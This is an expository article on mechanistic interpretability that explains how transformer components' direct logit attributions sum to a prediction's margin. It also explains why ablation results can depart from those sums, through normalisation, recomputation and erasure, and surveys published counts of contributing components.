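# Do a Model's Components Add Up to Its Prediction? Summed Logit Contributions and Joint Ablation Tests

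## What does it mean for components to add up evidence for a prediction?

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Most current language models are transformers, which are neural networks made of stacked layers. In a standard transformer, the score behind each probability is the sum of numbers supplied by many internal parts, or components. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour through its internal parts, use these numbers to work out which components produced a given prediction. The numbers can also be read as separate pieces of evidence that add up to the prediction. If the pieces are separate, removing several components and running the model again should lower the prediction's score by exactly the total those components had supplied.

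### How a transformer arrives at a score

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each token position, it keeps a vector of 768 numbers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. In GPT-2, this vector starts as the sum of two learned vectors, called embeddings, one for the token and one for its position. Each layer then computes something from the residual stream and adds the result to it.

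After the last layer, the network compares the final vector at the last position with a learned output vector for each token in the vocabulary. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. This inner product is the token's logit, its raw score. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(logit of the token) / Z

Here Z is the total of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities are positive and sum to one.

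Two kinds of component write into the residual stream. One kind, the attention head, moves information between positions. It computes how much weight to give each token so far, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from those tokens' residual streams, and writes a transformed version of that average at the current position. Programmers usually implement a layer's heads together, stacking their results into one long vector and multiplying it by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this matrix splits into one block per head, so the layer's output equals the sum of the heads' separate outputs.

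A feed-forward block (MLP) works on one position at a time, and Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, split it into units in much the same way. GPT-2 small has 3,072 units in each block. Each unit compares the incoming vector with a fixed pattern to get a coefficient, then multiplies a fixed output vector by it. The block's output is the sum over its units. A component can therefore be as large as a block or as small as a unit, and either way its output is added into the final residual vector.

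Each logit is an inner product, and the inner product of a sum is the sum of the inner products, so each component contributes its own share of every logit. This share is the component's direct logit attribution. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied this method to models as large as 70 billion parameters to find attention heads in which a user's instruction outweighed a conflicting instruction from the system's operator.

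Plain addition is a design choice, and some recent models depart from it. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) explains that ordinary residual connections add every layer's output with a fixed coefficient of one. GPT-2 uses these ordinary connections. A newer design called Attention Residuals, used by the model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), computes a weight for each earlier output from the content of that output. The vector that a layer receives is still a sum, but the weights come from a softmax over all the earlier outputs, so a change in one output alters the weight on the others. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes another departure, a residual stream several times wider than usual whose parts a matrix mixes at every layer.

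### The indirect object task

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which tests GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences that mention two people, one of them twice. For example, in "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification (IOI), is convenient because the answer is a single token with one obvious rival, the other name.

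Over 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and it was higher in 99.3% of them. The right name's mean probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on this task. That is probably lower than 99.3% because Wang and colleagues only check whether "Mary" scores higher than "John", which is easier than scoring higher than every other token in the vocabulary.

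GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of twelve layers, and only a few of them have a large direct influence on the gap between the names' scores. Wang and colleagues found three "name mover" heads in the late layers that attend to "Mary" and copy the name towards the output. Two other late heads lower the score of the name they attend to. The researchers speculate that these negative heads hedge the prediction, which would limit the penalty in training when the model is wrong. Because of these heads, the sum contains large negative terms as well as large positive ones.

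### The margin as log odds

The gap between the logit of the predicted token and that of a named rival is the margin. It has an exact meaning in terms of probability. Both tokens' probabilities have the same denominator Z, so Z cancels when one divides them:

P(Mary) / P(John) = exp(logit of Mary − logit of John)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log [P(Mary) / P(John)] = logit of Mary − logit of John = margin

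The same cancellation relates the margin to the loss that training minimises. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) shows that the difference between two tokens' cross-entropy losses (the negative logarithms of their probabilities) is exactly the difference between their logits. Sampling at a temperature other than one divides all logits by that temperature, which divides the log odds by the same number and does not change the order of the tokens.

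A margin of 3.56 therefore corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John". These odds do not depend on how much probability goes to the other 50,255 tokens. Those tokens receive roughly half the probability, which is why the mean probability can be 49% while the success rate is 99.3%.

Because the margin is a logarithm, adding to it multiplies the odds. Take an invented model with three attention heads, one feed-forward block and no other complications, and suppose the components supply these amounts on the Mary and John sentence:

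| Source | To Mary's logit | To John's logit | To the margin | Factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Head A | 3.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 | 7.39 |
| Head B | 2.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 | 4.48 |
| Head C | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.37 |
| Feed-forward block | 0.5 | 0.0 | +0.5 | 1.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | 2.0 | +3.0 | 20.1 |

The fourth column sums to 3.0, and the last column multiplies to 20.1, which is e to the power of 3. If the exponentiated logits of all other tokens total 150, "Mary" gets a probability of 48.5% and "John" 2.4%. With no other tokens, the probabilities would be 95.3% and 4.7%. The ratio of Mary's probability to John's is 20.1 in both cases.

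In the table, Head A adds 3.0 to the logit of "Mary" but only 2.0 to the margin, because support common to both names cancels. Much more can cancel when two tokens have similar output vectors. *Projective Incidence Calculus* (2026), a guide to the arithmetic of transformer outputs, gives an example in which the two vectors have unit length and an inner product of 0.95. A component that adds 3 to the winner's logit then moves the margin by only 0.15. So a statement of how much a component contributes is incomplete without specifying the rival token.

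### Weight of evidence and products of experts

*Weight of Evidence*, I. J. Good's 1985 survey of the concept, defines the weight of evidence for a hypothesis as the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Adding this weight to the hypothesis's initial log odds gives its new log odds.

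Good's example is a die that is either fair or loaded so as to show a six one time in three. Each six doubles the odds that it is loaded (1/3 divided by 1/6), and each other result multiplies them by 4/5. Two sixes and a four therefore multiply the odds by 3.2, and the logarithm of 3.2 is the sum of the logarithms for the three throws. Turing supplied units for these weights: the "natural ban" for natural logarithms, and the deciban, which is a tenth of the base-10 unit. Good took a deciban to be about the smallest weight that human judgment can perceive. The margin of 3.0 in the table comes to 13 decibans.

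The embedding serves fairly well as the starting odds. Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and a readout, can at best learn which tokens tend to follow each token, as "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". In deeper models, this direct path still does some of this, and the components add information from the rest of the text.

The weights of evidence from the die throws can be added because the throws are independent. *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence* (Good, 2003) restates Good's general rule: the weight of two pieces of evidence equals the weight of the first plus the weight of the second *given the first*. The words "given the first" can be dropped only if the two pieces are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. If a juror hears the same testimony twice, for example, the repetition should have a weight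 of zero.

A transformer's readout does not correct for evidence that heads share. If heads A and B both copy "Mary" from the same earlier word, the sum includes both contributions in full. Training may have already set the sizes of the two contributions so that their total is about right. In that case, each contribution is a share of a joint weight, and its size does not measure how strong the head's evidence would be by itself.

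Products of experts are machine learning's version of this idea. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, combined several simple probability models, the "experts", by multiplying their distributions and rescaling the result to sum to one. A product can be sharper than any of its experts, while the usual alternative, a mixture, averages the distributions and so cannot be sharper than its sharpest model. A product can also favour an outcome that no expert ranks first. In *Projective Incidence Calculus*, for example, two components give three tokens the scores (2, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 3). The totals are (4, 3, 3), so the first token wins although neither component ranks it first.

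Softmax over summed logits is a product of experts in this sense. If every token starts with equal mass, and each component multiplies a token's mass by the exponential of the component's contribution to that token's logit, the final mass on each token is proportional to the exponential of its total logit. Rescaling the masses to sum to 1 gives the softmax. Geva and colleagues derive the same multiplying factor for single feed-forward units. The factors don't have to be probabilities, since Hinton requires only that they be positive.

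Once the data are fixed, the hidden states of Hinton's different experts are also independent, because the only path between them runs through the data. This doesn't carry over to transformers, which have other paths between components. The heads within one layer run in parallel, which is why Elhage and colleagues call them "independent and additive", but a head in layer 10 takes its input from a stream to which the heads of layers 1 to 9 have already added. The analogy with evidence is exact for the arithmetic, but it doesn't settle whether the components are independent.

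### Two claims about the same sum

To find out, researchers use ablation. They replace a component's output with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average over other texts, and rerun the model. A coalition is a set of components that they remove or keep as a group.

"The components add up" can mean two things. The first is that the contributions of all components, measured in a single run of the intact model, sum to the margin. This follows from algebra, and checking it requires no change to the network. The second is that removing a coalition of components lowers the margin by exactly the sum of what its members contributed in the intact run. Algebra doesn't guarantee this, because the remaining components recompute their outputs from a stream that lacks the coalition's outputs.

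Suppose an experimenter sets heads A and B in the table to zero. Their contributions total 3.5, the coalition's attribution sum. Subtracting this from the margin of 3.0 gives a predicted margin of −0.5, which would put "John" ahead. But suppose head C is in a later layer and its output opposes whichever name the earlier heads have promoted. Without A and B, C has nothing to oppose, so its contribution rises from −1.0 to zero. The margin in the rerun is then +0.5, and "Mary" stays ahead. The joint effect, meaning the actual fall in the margin, is 2.5 instead of 3.5. Removing A and B in two separate runs and adding the two losses would give a third figure, the sum of single effects, which may differ from both. The first claim, that the contributions add up to the margin, holds exactly both before and after the removal.

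The sum can also err in the other direction and underestimate the effect of removing a component. In the IOI task, Wang and colleagues identified four "S-inhibition heads", which attend to the second "John" and write a signal that turns the name movers' attention away from that name. These heads influence the answer through the name movers and contribute little to the logits directly. When the researchers replaced only the signal that reaches the logits through the name movers, the logit gap between the two names shrank. An attribution sum counts this influence as part of the name movers' contributions, so it can greatly underestimate the effect of removing the S-inhibition heads.

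## When do the contributions sum exactly to the margin?

The invented model in the last example computed the logits directly from the final residual vector. Real transformers first normalise that vector by dividing it by a measure of its size, which depends on all the components together. The contributions still sum exactly to the margin if we use the size measured in the intact run to scale them and include every vector that was added to form the final residual vector.

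### The formula

Write d_j for the vector that component j adds at the last position. The final residual vector r is the sum of all these vectors. LayerNorm, the normalisation in GPT-2, then changes r in four steps:

1. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries from each entry.
2. It divides the result by s, the standard deviation of the entries.
3. It multiplies each entry by a learned number, the gain.
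4. It adds a learned bias vector.

Some models use a simpler version called RMSNorm, which leaves out the first and fourth steps and divides by the root mean square of the entries. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studies a 7-billion-parameter model that uses RMSNorm.

Only the division stands in the way of a plain sum, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, because it removes one direction from the space, and the gains and the bias are fixed numbers. One can therefore move all three into the output vectors. Let U_t and U_v be the output vectors of the predicted token t and its rival v. Multiply U_t − U_v entry by entry by the gains, subtract the mean of the result from each entry, and call what remains w. The margin M is then

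M = (r · w) / s + b

The dot stands for the inner product, and b is a constant for that pair of tokens. It is the inner product of LayerNorm's bias vector with U_t − U_v, plus the difference between the two tokens' output biases in models that have them. Replacing r with the sum of the component outputs gives

M = D_1 + D_2 + … + b, where D_j = (d_j · w) / s

D_j is component j's direct logit attribution (DLA) to the margin, with s taken from the intact run.

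The formula combines two earlier ideas. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies a model's output weights to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there. Elhage and colleagues then described the stream as a sum of component outputs. DLA applies the lens to one term of that sum. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) wrote out the formula for the gap between two tokens' logits and split each attention layer's contribution by input token. When GPT-2 small prefers "has" to "have" in one of their sentences, the method attributes the preference to "report", the main noun of the subject.

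A component can raise every logit by the same amount without changing any probability or margin. Researchers who study single logits, such as McGrath and colleagues, therefore first subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, but a margin doesn't need this correction.

### What the sum has to include

The equality holds only if the terms cover all of r. The token and position embeddings are part of r, so they need a term. GPT-2's attention and feed-forward layers also add fixed bias vectors, which need either their own terms or to be included in their layer's term. Ferrando and colleagues keep the attention layers' output biases separate from the input tokens' shares.

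In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) avoids the second complication by training a model with GPT-2 small's architecture but no biases. He divides each logit among feed-forward units and attention channels. A channel is a single number inside a head that multiplies a fixed output vector. Each of the twelve layers has 3,072 units and 768 channels, which makes 46,080 terms in total. These terms omit part of the logit, because the embeddings also contribute to it directly.

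The total does not depend on how finely the network is divided. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) confirmed this case by case for attention layers and their heads. But each vector must be counted only once, and adding a block's contribution to those of its own units would count the units twice.

The sum also includes only outputs at the last position. In an IOI sentence, a head's output at the position of the second "John" is not a term in the sum. It can affect the answer only if a later head carries it to the last position.

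Some researchers leave normalisation out of the formula, as Zeng and colleagues do when they compare the influence of user and system instructions. Leaving out s multiplies all contributions to one prediction by the same number, so it does not change which of two contributions is larger. Leaving out the gains can change the order, unless the output vectors already include them. Comparing contributions between prompts also requires s, because s differs from prompt to prompt.

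### Why the final scale cannot reverse a margin

After an ablation the final vector has a new standard deviation, s′. To isolate the effect of this change, suppose an experimenter sets a coalition's outputs to zero and holds the output of every other component at its intact value. Let A be the coalition's attribution sum. The vector that remains has an inner product with w of s × (M − b − A), so the new margin is

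M′ = (s / s′) × (M − b − A) + b

If b is zero, this becomes

M′ = (s / s′) × (M − A)

The attribution sum gives a predicted margin of M − A. The true margin is that prediction multiplied by a positive number, so it has the same sign but can be larger or smaller.

The invented model from before shows the difference between rescaling and recomputation. Its margin was 3.0, and heads A and B supplied 3.5 of it. Head C supplied −1.0, which disappeared when A and B were gone. Suppose that s was 10 in the intact run and that removing the two heads lowers it to 8. The margin after the removal then depends on the scale and on head C as follows:

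| | Scale kept at 10 | Scale updated to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Head C keeps its old output | −0.5 | −0.625 |
| Head C recomputes its output | +0.5 | +0.625 |

Updating the scale increases the magnitude of the margin by a quarter in both rows without changing its sign. "Mary" stays ahead only because head C changed its output.

In real models the scale does tend to fall. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it in Pythia-160M, a small model in which each layer's attention heads and feed-forward block run in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. They studied one such head on the 2% of tokens to which it contributed most. Setting the head's output to zero lowered the scale on all of these tokens. Replacing it with its average output lowered the scale on 98.75%, and replacing it with its output on unrelated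 text lowered the scale on 90.66%. They suggest this happens because components often write in similar directions, so removing one shortens the whole vector.

A smaller scale amplifies the remaining contributions. Rushing and Nanda found cases in another last-layer head of the same model where zeroing the head raised the right token's logit, even though the head had supported that token. A margin can rise in the same way, but amplification can't change its sign, so it can't put the rival ahead. For example, if a head supplies 0.1 of a margin of 3.0 and removing it lowers the scale enough to multiply the rest by 1.05, the margin rises to 3.045.

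The change in scale causes an error of (s/s′ − 1) × (M − A), which is proportional to the predicted margin, M − A. The scale therefore matters least near the point where two tokens swap order, because the predicted margin is close to zero there.

Suppose attribution predicts that "John" wins, but "Mary" wins the real rerun. If b is zero, the final scale cannot have caused the reversal, so at least one later component must have changed its output. If b is not zero, as is usual in GPT-2, the scale can reverse the result, but only in a narrow range of cases. For example, if the components' part of the predicted margin is −0.5 and b is +0.6, attribution predicts that "Mary" wins by 0.1. If the scale falls from 10 to 8, the components' part becomes −0.625 while b stays the same, and "John" wins by 0.025. With these numbers, the reversal requires b to be between 0.5 and 0.625, so b must almost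 cancel the rest of the margin. Failed predictions against a fixed rival should therefore come mainly from recomputation.

Three details limit the argument. First, it assumes that the removed outputs become zero. If an experimenter substitutes another vector, the prediction must include that vector's contribution, which McGrath and colleagues expect to be negligible when the substitute comes from suitably unrelated text. Second, a token other than the named rival may take first place, which an attribution sum for one pair of tokens cannot predict. Without biases, rescaling cannot cause this, because it preserves the order of all the logits. Third, the argument covers only the final normalisation. Transformers also normalise the input to each layer, so removing a component rescales everything else that later layers receive. Those layers may then compute different outputs, which counts as recomputation.

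### How closely attribution matches the direct effect

The scale matters more for the size of an effect than for the sign of a margin. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured its influence on effect size in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. For each attention head in GPT-2 small, they subtracted the head's output from the final vector, renormalised the result and recorded how much the correct token's logit fell. They compared this fall with the head's DLA on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the measured effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%).

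A gap this large is less surprising given how small a single head's contribution is relative to the whole logit. Suppose a head contributes 0.1 to a logit of 10, and removing it multiplies the rest by 1.005. The remaining 9.9 becomes about 9.95, so the logit falls by 0.05, half of what DLA predicts. If the same head contributes 0.1 to a margin of 1.0, the margin falls by 0.096, which is close to the prediction. Since Baroni and colleagues measured single logits, their 49% probably overstates the error for most margins.

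They then removed normalisation from the model by replacing s with a constant, its average over many tokens, one normalisation step at a time. After each replacement, they trained the model briefly so that it could adjust. In the resulting model, the gap between DLA and the measured effect was 0.00%, as it must be when the readout is linear. A control model that received the same amount of extra training but kept its normalisation had a gap of 58%, so the extra training did not close the gap.

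The models without normalisation are slightly worse at prediction. On held-out web text, GPT-2 small's loss was 3.08, against 3.01 for the control. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the two losses were 2.51 and 2.48. The altered models are also overconfident, partly because they lack an effect that DLA with a fixed scale cannot measure. GPT-2 medium has three units in its last feed-forward block with large output vectors that move all logits by nearly the same amount, so their contribution to any margin is close to zero. But a larger output from these units increases s, which draws all the logits together and makes the model less confident. When Baroni and colleagues replaced each unit's activation with its average, the loss changed in the original model but not in the model without normalisation.

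Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation and letting the rest of the network respond. Some researchers had blamed normalisation for its errors. Baroni and colleagues tested this in the same models on 480 IOI prompts, replacing the residual stream before each layer, and found no improvement in the model without normalisation. They conclude that other nonlinear parts of the transformer probably cause the errors. Removing normalisation thus makes attribution exact for the direct path to the logits, but it does not make the response of later layers easier to predict.

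### Influence through later layers

McGrath and colleagues describe this distinction in terms of causal inference. A component's *total effect* is the change in the output when the component is changed and everything after it recomputes. Its *direct effect* is the change in the output when the component is changed but all other components keep their intact values. Its *indirect effect* is the change in the output when the component keeps its intact value but the others take the values they would have after the ablation. Up to sign, the total effect on the margin is the single effect measured by ablating one component, and DLA is the direct effect of setting the component to zero with the final scale held fixed.

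Direct effects in this sense add up exactly for any set of components, so an attribution sum is itself a direct effect. In the sum, an indirect effect counts toward the last component on its path, so the influence of the S-inhibition heads counts toward the name movers. On 1,209 factual prompts, McGrath and colleagues found, as expected, that ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while the effects of ablating the last layers were almost entirely direct.

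Being late in the network doesn't guarantee a direct effect, however. Agarwal and colleagues studied five open models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, that sometimes write a wrong plus or minus sign in an otherwise correct calculation. The tasks were 4×4 determinants and integration by parts. The researchers replayed each solution up to the token before the sign and measured the margin between the sign the model had written and the opposite one.

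In Gemma-3-27B, the late attention head with the highest direct logit attribution (DLA) contributed about zero to the wrong sign's margin in both tasks, while the strongest feed-forward layer contributed almost 3. Zeroing attention heads still had modest effects on the margin, which a DLA of zero would not predict. On 70 integration errors, zeroing one head in layer 60 lowered the wrong sign's margin by 1.01, and zeroing another raised it by 1.36. These heads acted through the feed-forward layers after them. On 73 new errors, the effects shrank to −0.45 and +0.51. Zeroing all the heads classed as favouring the wrong sign lowered the margin on the new errors by 0.80 and changed which sign was ahead in five cases, while zeroing a set of control heads moved the margin by only 0.02.

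Phi-4 shows the opposite. Head 33 in layer 36 had the largest DLA of any head in the comparison, 2.89 logits on determinants and 3.99 on integrals, more than any of Phi's feed-forward layers. Zeroing it lowered the margin by only 0.46 and 0.23, and the effect disappeared when the experiment was repeated. The final scale could account for some of the shortfall, because Phi's margins are very large. Agarwal and colleagues report a median margin of 17.8 for determinant errors, so each 5% of amplification after the head's removal would restore about 0.75 logits. Later components may also have compensated for the loss, which is called self-repair, or they may have been cancelling the head's output even before it was removed.

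### Contributions that later heads erase

Elhage and colleagues suspected that some components learn to erase what earlier ones wrote to the residual stream, by reading it and adding its negative. This would free space in the stream, which has far fewer dimensions than a transformer has units and head outputs. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) reports a clear case in a four-layer model called GELU-4L.

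The researchers measured how much of each component's output remained in the residual stream at later layers. They took the inner product of the stream with the output and divided it by the output's squared length, which gives 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if none is left. For one head in the first layer, this figure stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention heads ran, then dropped to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 90% of the first head's output. When the researchers subtracted that output from what the six heads copy, the figure stayed at 0.91. The erasure therefore depended mostly on the first head's output being present in what the six heads copied.

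An exact sum includes both the first head's contribution and the six other heads' partial erasure of it. Across 30 text samples, Janiak and colleagues compared the first head's contribution to the margin between the top two tokens with the part of the six heads' contributions that came from reading the first head's output. The correlation was −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled 61% of the first head's apparent contribution. If the first head contributes 1.0 and the erasing heads contribute −0.61, the sum correctly gives 0.39 for the group. But a coalition that contains only the first head has an attribution sum of 1.0. Removing that head also stops the erasure, so the margin falls by only about 0.39 if no other components respond.

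Janiak and colleagues also built four prompts on which the first head's DLA is misleading. One is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", for which the model correctly gives "bottom" a logit 1.07 higher than "top". The head has a high DLA in favour of "bottom". If this contribution depended on the sentence, feeding the head unrelated text should have removed it. But the head's DLA hardly changed across 300 unrelated texts, whereas the same test severely altered the contributions of four other heads with high DLA.

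The result concerns one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues leave open how common such heads are. This head favours "bottom" over "top" on almost any text, much as a fixed bias would. Its contribution is part of the margin but carries no evidence from the sentence about which word comes next, and the sum does not distinguish it from contributions that do.

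## How many components share in a prediction?

An exact sum of contributions to a logit can have tens of thousands of terms, and its total is the same whether three terms supply nearly all of it or thousands share it. Researchers can use attribution to distinguish these cases without removing any components. Published counts range from a few dozen components to more than two hundred thousand, mostly because researchers count in different ways.

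### The additive motif

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, introduced the term "additive motif" to describe how models recall facts. They wrote 106 prompts by hand, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations. Their main model was Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. By their definition, a model answers additively if three conditions hold:

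1. Several components each raise the right answer's logit directly.
2. These components differ in which other tokens they raise.
3. Their contributions reinforce one another on the right answer, which need not be the top token of any single component.

Each prompt offers two sources of information, the subject ("The Colosseum") and the relation ("is in the country of"). To find out which source a head draws on, the researchers split its DLA according to the tokens it attends to. They call it a subject head if the subject's tokens supply more than ten times as much as the relation's, a relation head if the reverse holds, and a mixed head otherwise. Together with the feed-forward layers, this gives four kinds of contributor:

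| Kind of component | Tokens it raises | Share of the right answer's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Facts about the subject, whatever the question | 18% |
| Relation heads | Many answers of the type the question asks for | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both | 27% |
| Feed-forward layers | Many answers of the type the question asks for | 30% |

The shares leave out several components that lower the right answer's logit.

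Subject heads raise the logits of words associated with the subject, even words that have nothing to do with the question. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", for example, one raises "basketball". Relation heads raise words that fit the relation, even if they don't fit the subject. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the strongest relation head raises "territory" most and puts "England" ahead of "France". Mixed heads use both the subject and the relation. One raises "Italy" by 0.96 through its attention to "The Colosseum" and by another 0.30 through its attention to the relation.

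The model's top three tokens for the Colosseum prompt are "Italy", "Albania" and "Rome". "Italy" gets support both as a country and as a fact about the Colosseum, while "Albania" gets only the first kind of support and "Rome" only the second. No single kind of component therefore has to be sufficient to produce the answer. Chughtai and colleagues tested this by cutting the direct path from each kind of component to the logits while leaving its influence on later layers intact. The loss rose in every case across eight relations, by between 11% and 714%.

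Suppose a model decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed bias adds 1.5 to the logit for "false". For the number 12, "true" wins by 0.5. If either circuit were removed, "true" would lose by 0.5. A sum of separate contributions can therefore express a condition that requires two things at once.

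The shares in the table are shares of the right answer's logit relative to the average token, so they don't apply to margins between two specific tokens. Most of the relation heads' contribution should cancel in the margin of "Italy" over "Albania", because those heads raise both countries, and much of the subject heads' contribution should cancel in the margin of "Italy" over "Rome". Chughtai and colleagues make a similar point about the IOI task, where the margin between "Mary" and "John" shows how the model picks the right name but not how it works out that the next word should be a name.

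The motif requires the contributions to be independent, but the evidence for independence is weaker in a larger model. In Pythia-2.8B, relation heads hardly respond to a change of subject. In Pythia-6.9B, one head that attends only to the relation raises the logit for "basketball" when the subject is Michael Jordan and for "soccer" when it is David Beckham. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation's tokens to the subject's, the head stopped favouring the right sport. Earlier layers had evidently copied information about the subject to the relation's position. The head's contribution is still a separate term in the sum from those of the subject heads, but they all depend partly on the same information about the subject.

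### The participation ratio

Four kinds of contributor can still mean hundreds of heads and units. Scott (2026), in *What a Transformer Retrieves and What It Computes*, the paper that *Projective Incidence Calculus* accompanies, estimates the effective number with a statistic called the participation ratio (PR). If c_j is source j's contribution to the winning token's logit, then

PR = (sum of all c_j)² / (sum of all c_j²)

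Ten equal contributions give a PR of 10, and a single contribution gives 1. If the contributions are positive but unequal, the PR falls between 1 and the number of sources.

Scott measured the PR in two versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and in four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The samples were small, about 300 to 500 contexts of 64 tokens for the Qwen models, and Scott describes the figures as indicative. The PR was 42 to 49 in the Qwen models. In the Pythia models it was as follows:

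| Model | Attention heads | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 48 | 13 |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 27 |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 63 |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 35 |

The ratio rises with the number of heads rather than the number of parameters. The formula partly explains this, because splitting one source into two equal halves leaves the numerator unchanged and shrinks the denominator. Treating whole attention and feed-forward blocks as the sources, Scott finds that only about 8 to 10 of 49 effectively support a prediction in Qwen.

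A PR of 45 also limits how much any one source can supply. The squared shares of the total must sum to 1/45, so the largest share cannot exceed the square root of 1/45, or about 15%. This supports Scott's conclusion that no source dominates, but not the further description of the sum as uniform, since a few sources near 10% and a long tail of small ones could also give a PR of 45.

Opposing contributions make the ratio harder to read as a count. In the invented model from earlier, the sources supply 1.0, 3.0, 2.0, −1.5 and 0.5 to the logit of "Mary". The PR is 25/16.5, or about 1.5, even though five sources contribute and the largest supplies only 3.0 of the 5.0 total. If all five were positive, the PR would be 3.9. Computing the ratio from contributions to the margin would leave out support that all tokens share, but it would not solve this problem.

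### Tokens that win only in the total

Contributions can be widely spread without each contributor favouring the predicted token by itself. Scott therefore took the 12 largest contributors to each predicted token and counted how many of them raise that token's logit more than any other token's.

To see where this number is low, Scott built a store of simple rules for proposing the next token, including tables of common word sequences, rules for copying earlier text and a list of grammatical words. In the Qwen models, about 25% of predictions were the first choice of at least one rule. Another 60% were among the rules' candidates but were not any rule's first choice. The remaining 15%, which Scott calls composed, were not among the candidates, though a larger store would shrink this share. The PR was about the same in all three groups, so even a prediction that a word-sequence table can reproduce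 is a sum of many small contributions inside the model.

The groups did differ in how many large contributors ranked the predicted token first. For 84% of composed tokens in one Qwen model and 76% in the other, none of the 12 large contributors ranked it first. The share of tokens that no contributor of any size ranked first may be lower, because a smaller contributor might have ranked some of them first. In the two smallest Pythia models, large contributors almost never ranked the predicted token first in any group.

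This happens in the earlier example, where components with scores of (2, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 3) produce a total of (4, 3, 3). Even then, the prediction may not need every component. If we add a third component with scores of (0, 0.5, 0), the total becomes (4, 3.5, 3). The first token still wins and no component ranks it first, but the original two components would be enough without the third. Scott calls a composed token irreducible only if no smaller set of sources would rank it first. This is a much stronger condition than requiring that no single source ranks it first, and testing it by arithmetic alone assumes that removing some sources would not change the others.

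Ranking first is also a demanding test, since Qwen's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens. Oskin finds that most contributors come close. In his model with GPT-2 small's architecture, components that rank the predicted token in their own top 100 supply two thirds of the contribution to it, and those that rank it in their top 1,000 supply 93%. He calls these components "aimed near misses". A typical contributor's output has a cosine similarity of only 0.07 with the direction that favours the predicted token, and the strongest contributor's has 0.16. Adding the outputs raises the similarity to 0.45. The outputs are nearly at right angles to one another, so they mainly share a small part that points in the favoured direction, while the rest of each output points elsewhere. This fits the additive motif's condition that contributors differ in what else they promote.

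### Cancellation and the three denominators

A common way to count contributors is to rank them and ask how many it takes to reach 90% of the total. With contributions of both signs, the "total" can mean three things. Oskin compares them:

- The net total adds all contributions with their signs, so it equals what the components deliver to the logit.
- The positive total adds only the contributions that raise the token.
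- The absolute total adds the sizes of all contributions and ignores their signs.

Suppose 40 components contribute to a logit. Two supply +4 each, 20 supply +1 each and 18 supply −1 each. The counts are then:

| Denominator | Total | 90% of the total | Components needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 10 | 9.0 | 3 |
| Positive | 28 | 25.2 | 20 |
| Absolute | 46 | 41.4 | 36 |

The contributions are the same in every row. In Oskin's model the gap is far larger, because the opposing contributions add up to about 20 times the net. Across 115 predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.3, the median number of components needed, out of 46,080, was 53 with the net total, 11,974 with the positive total and 23,971 with the absolute total.

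He found the same pattern in twelve models from other developers, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The net count ranged from 31 in OPT-125M to 330 in Mistral 7B, while the absolute count ranged from 3,291 to 210,394. The net count grows much more slowly than model size. It is 81 for GPT-2 small, about 0.18% of the model's components, and 191 for Qwen2.5 7B, about 0.03%.

Oskin regards the larger counts as wrong because they treat contributions against the token as part of the explanation for it. His objection is sound if the aim is to find the components that favour a token. The net count gives a short list of these, and removing them changes the prediction far more often than removing random components. The exact cutoff matters little, because raising it from 90% to 99% increased the count by only 16% to 25% in the models he checked.

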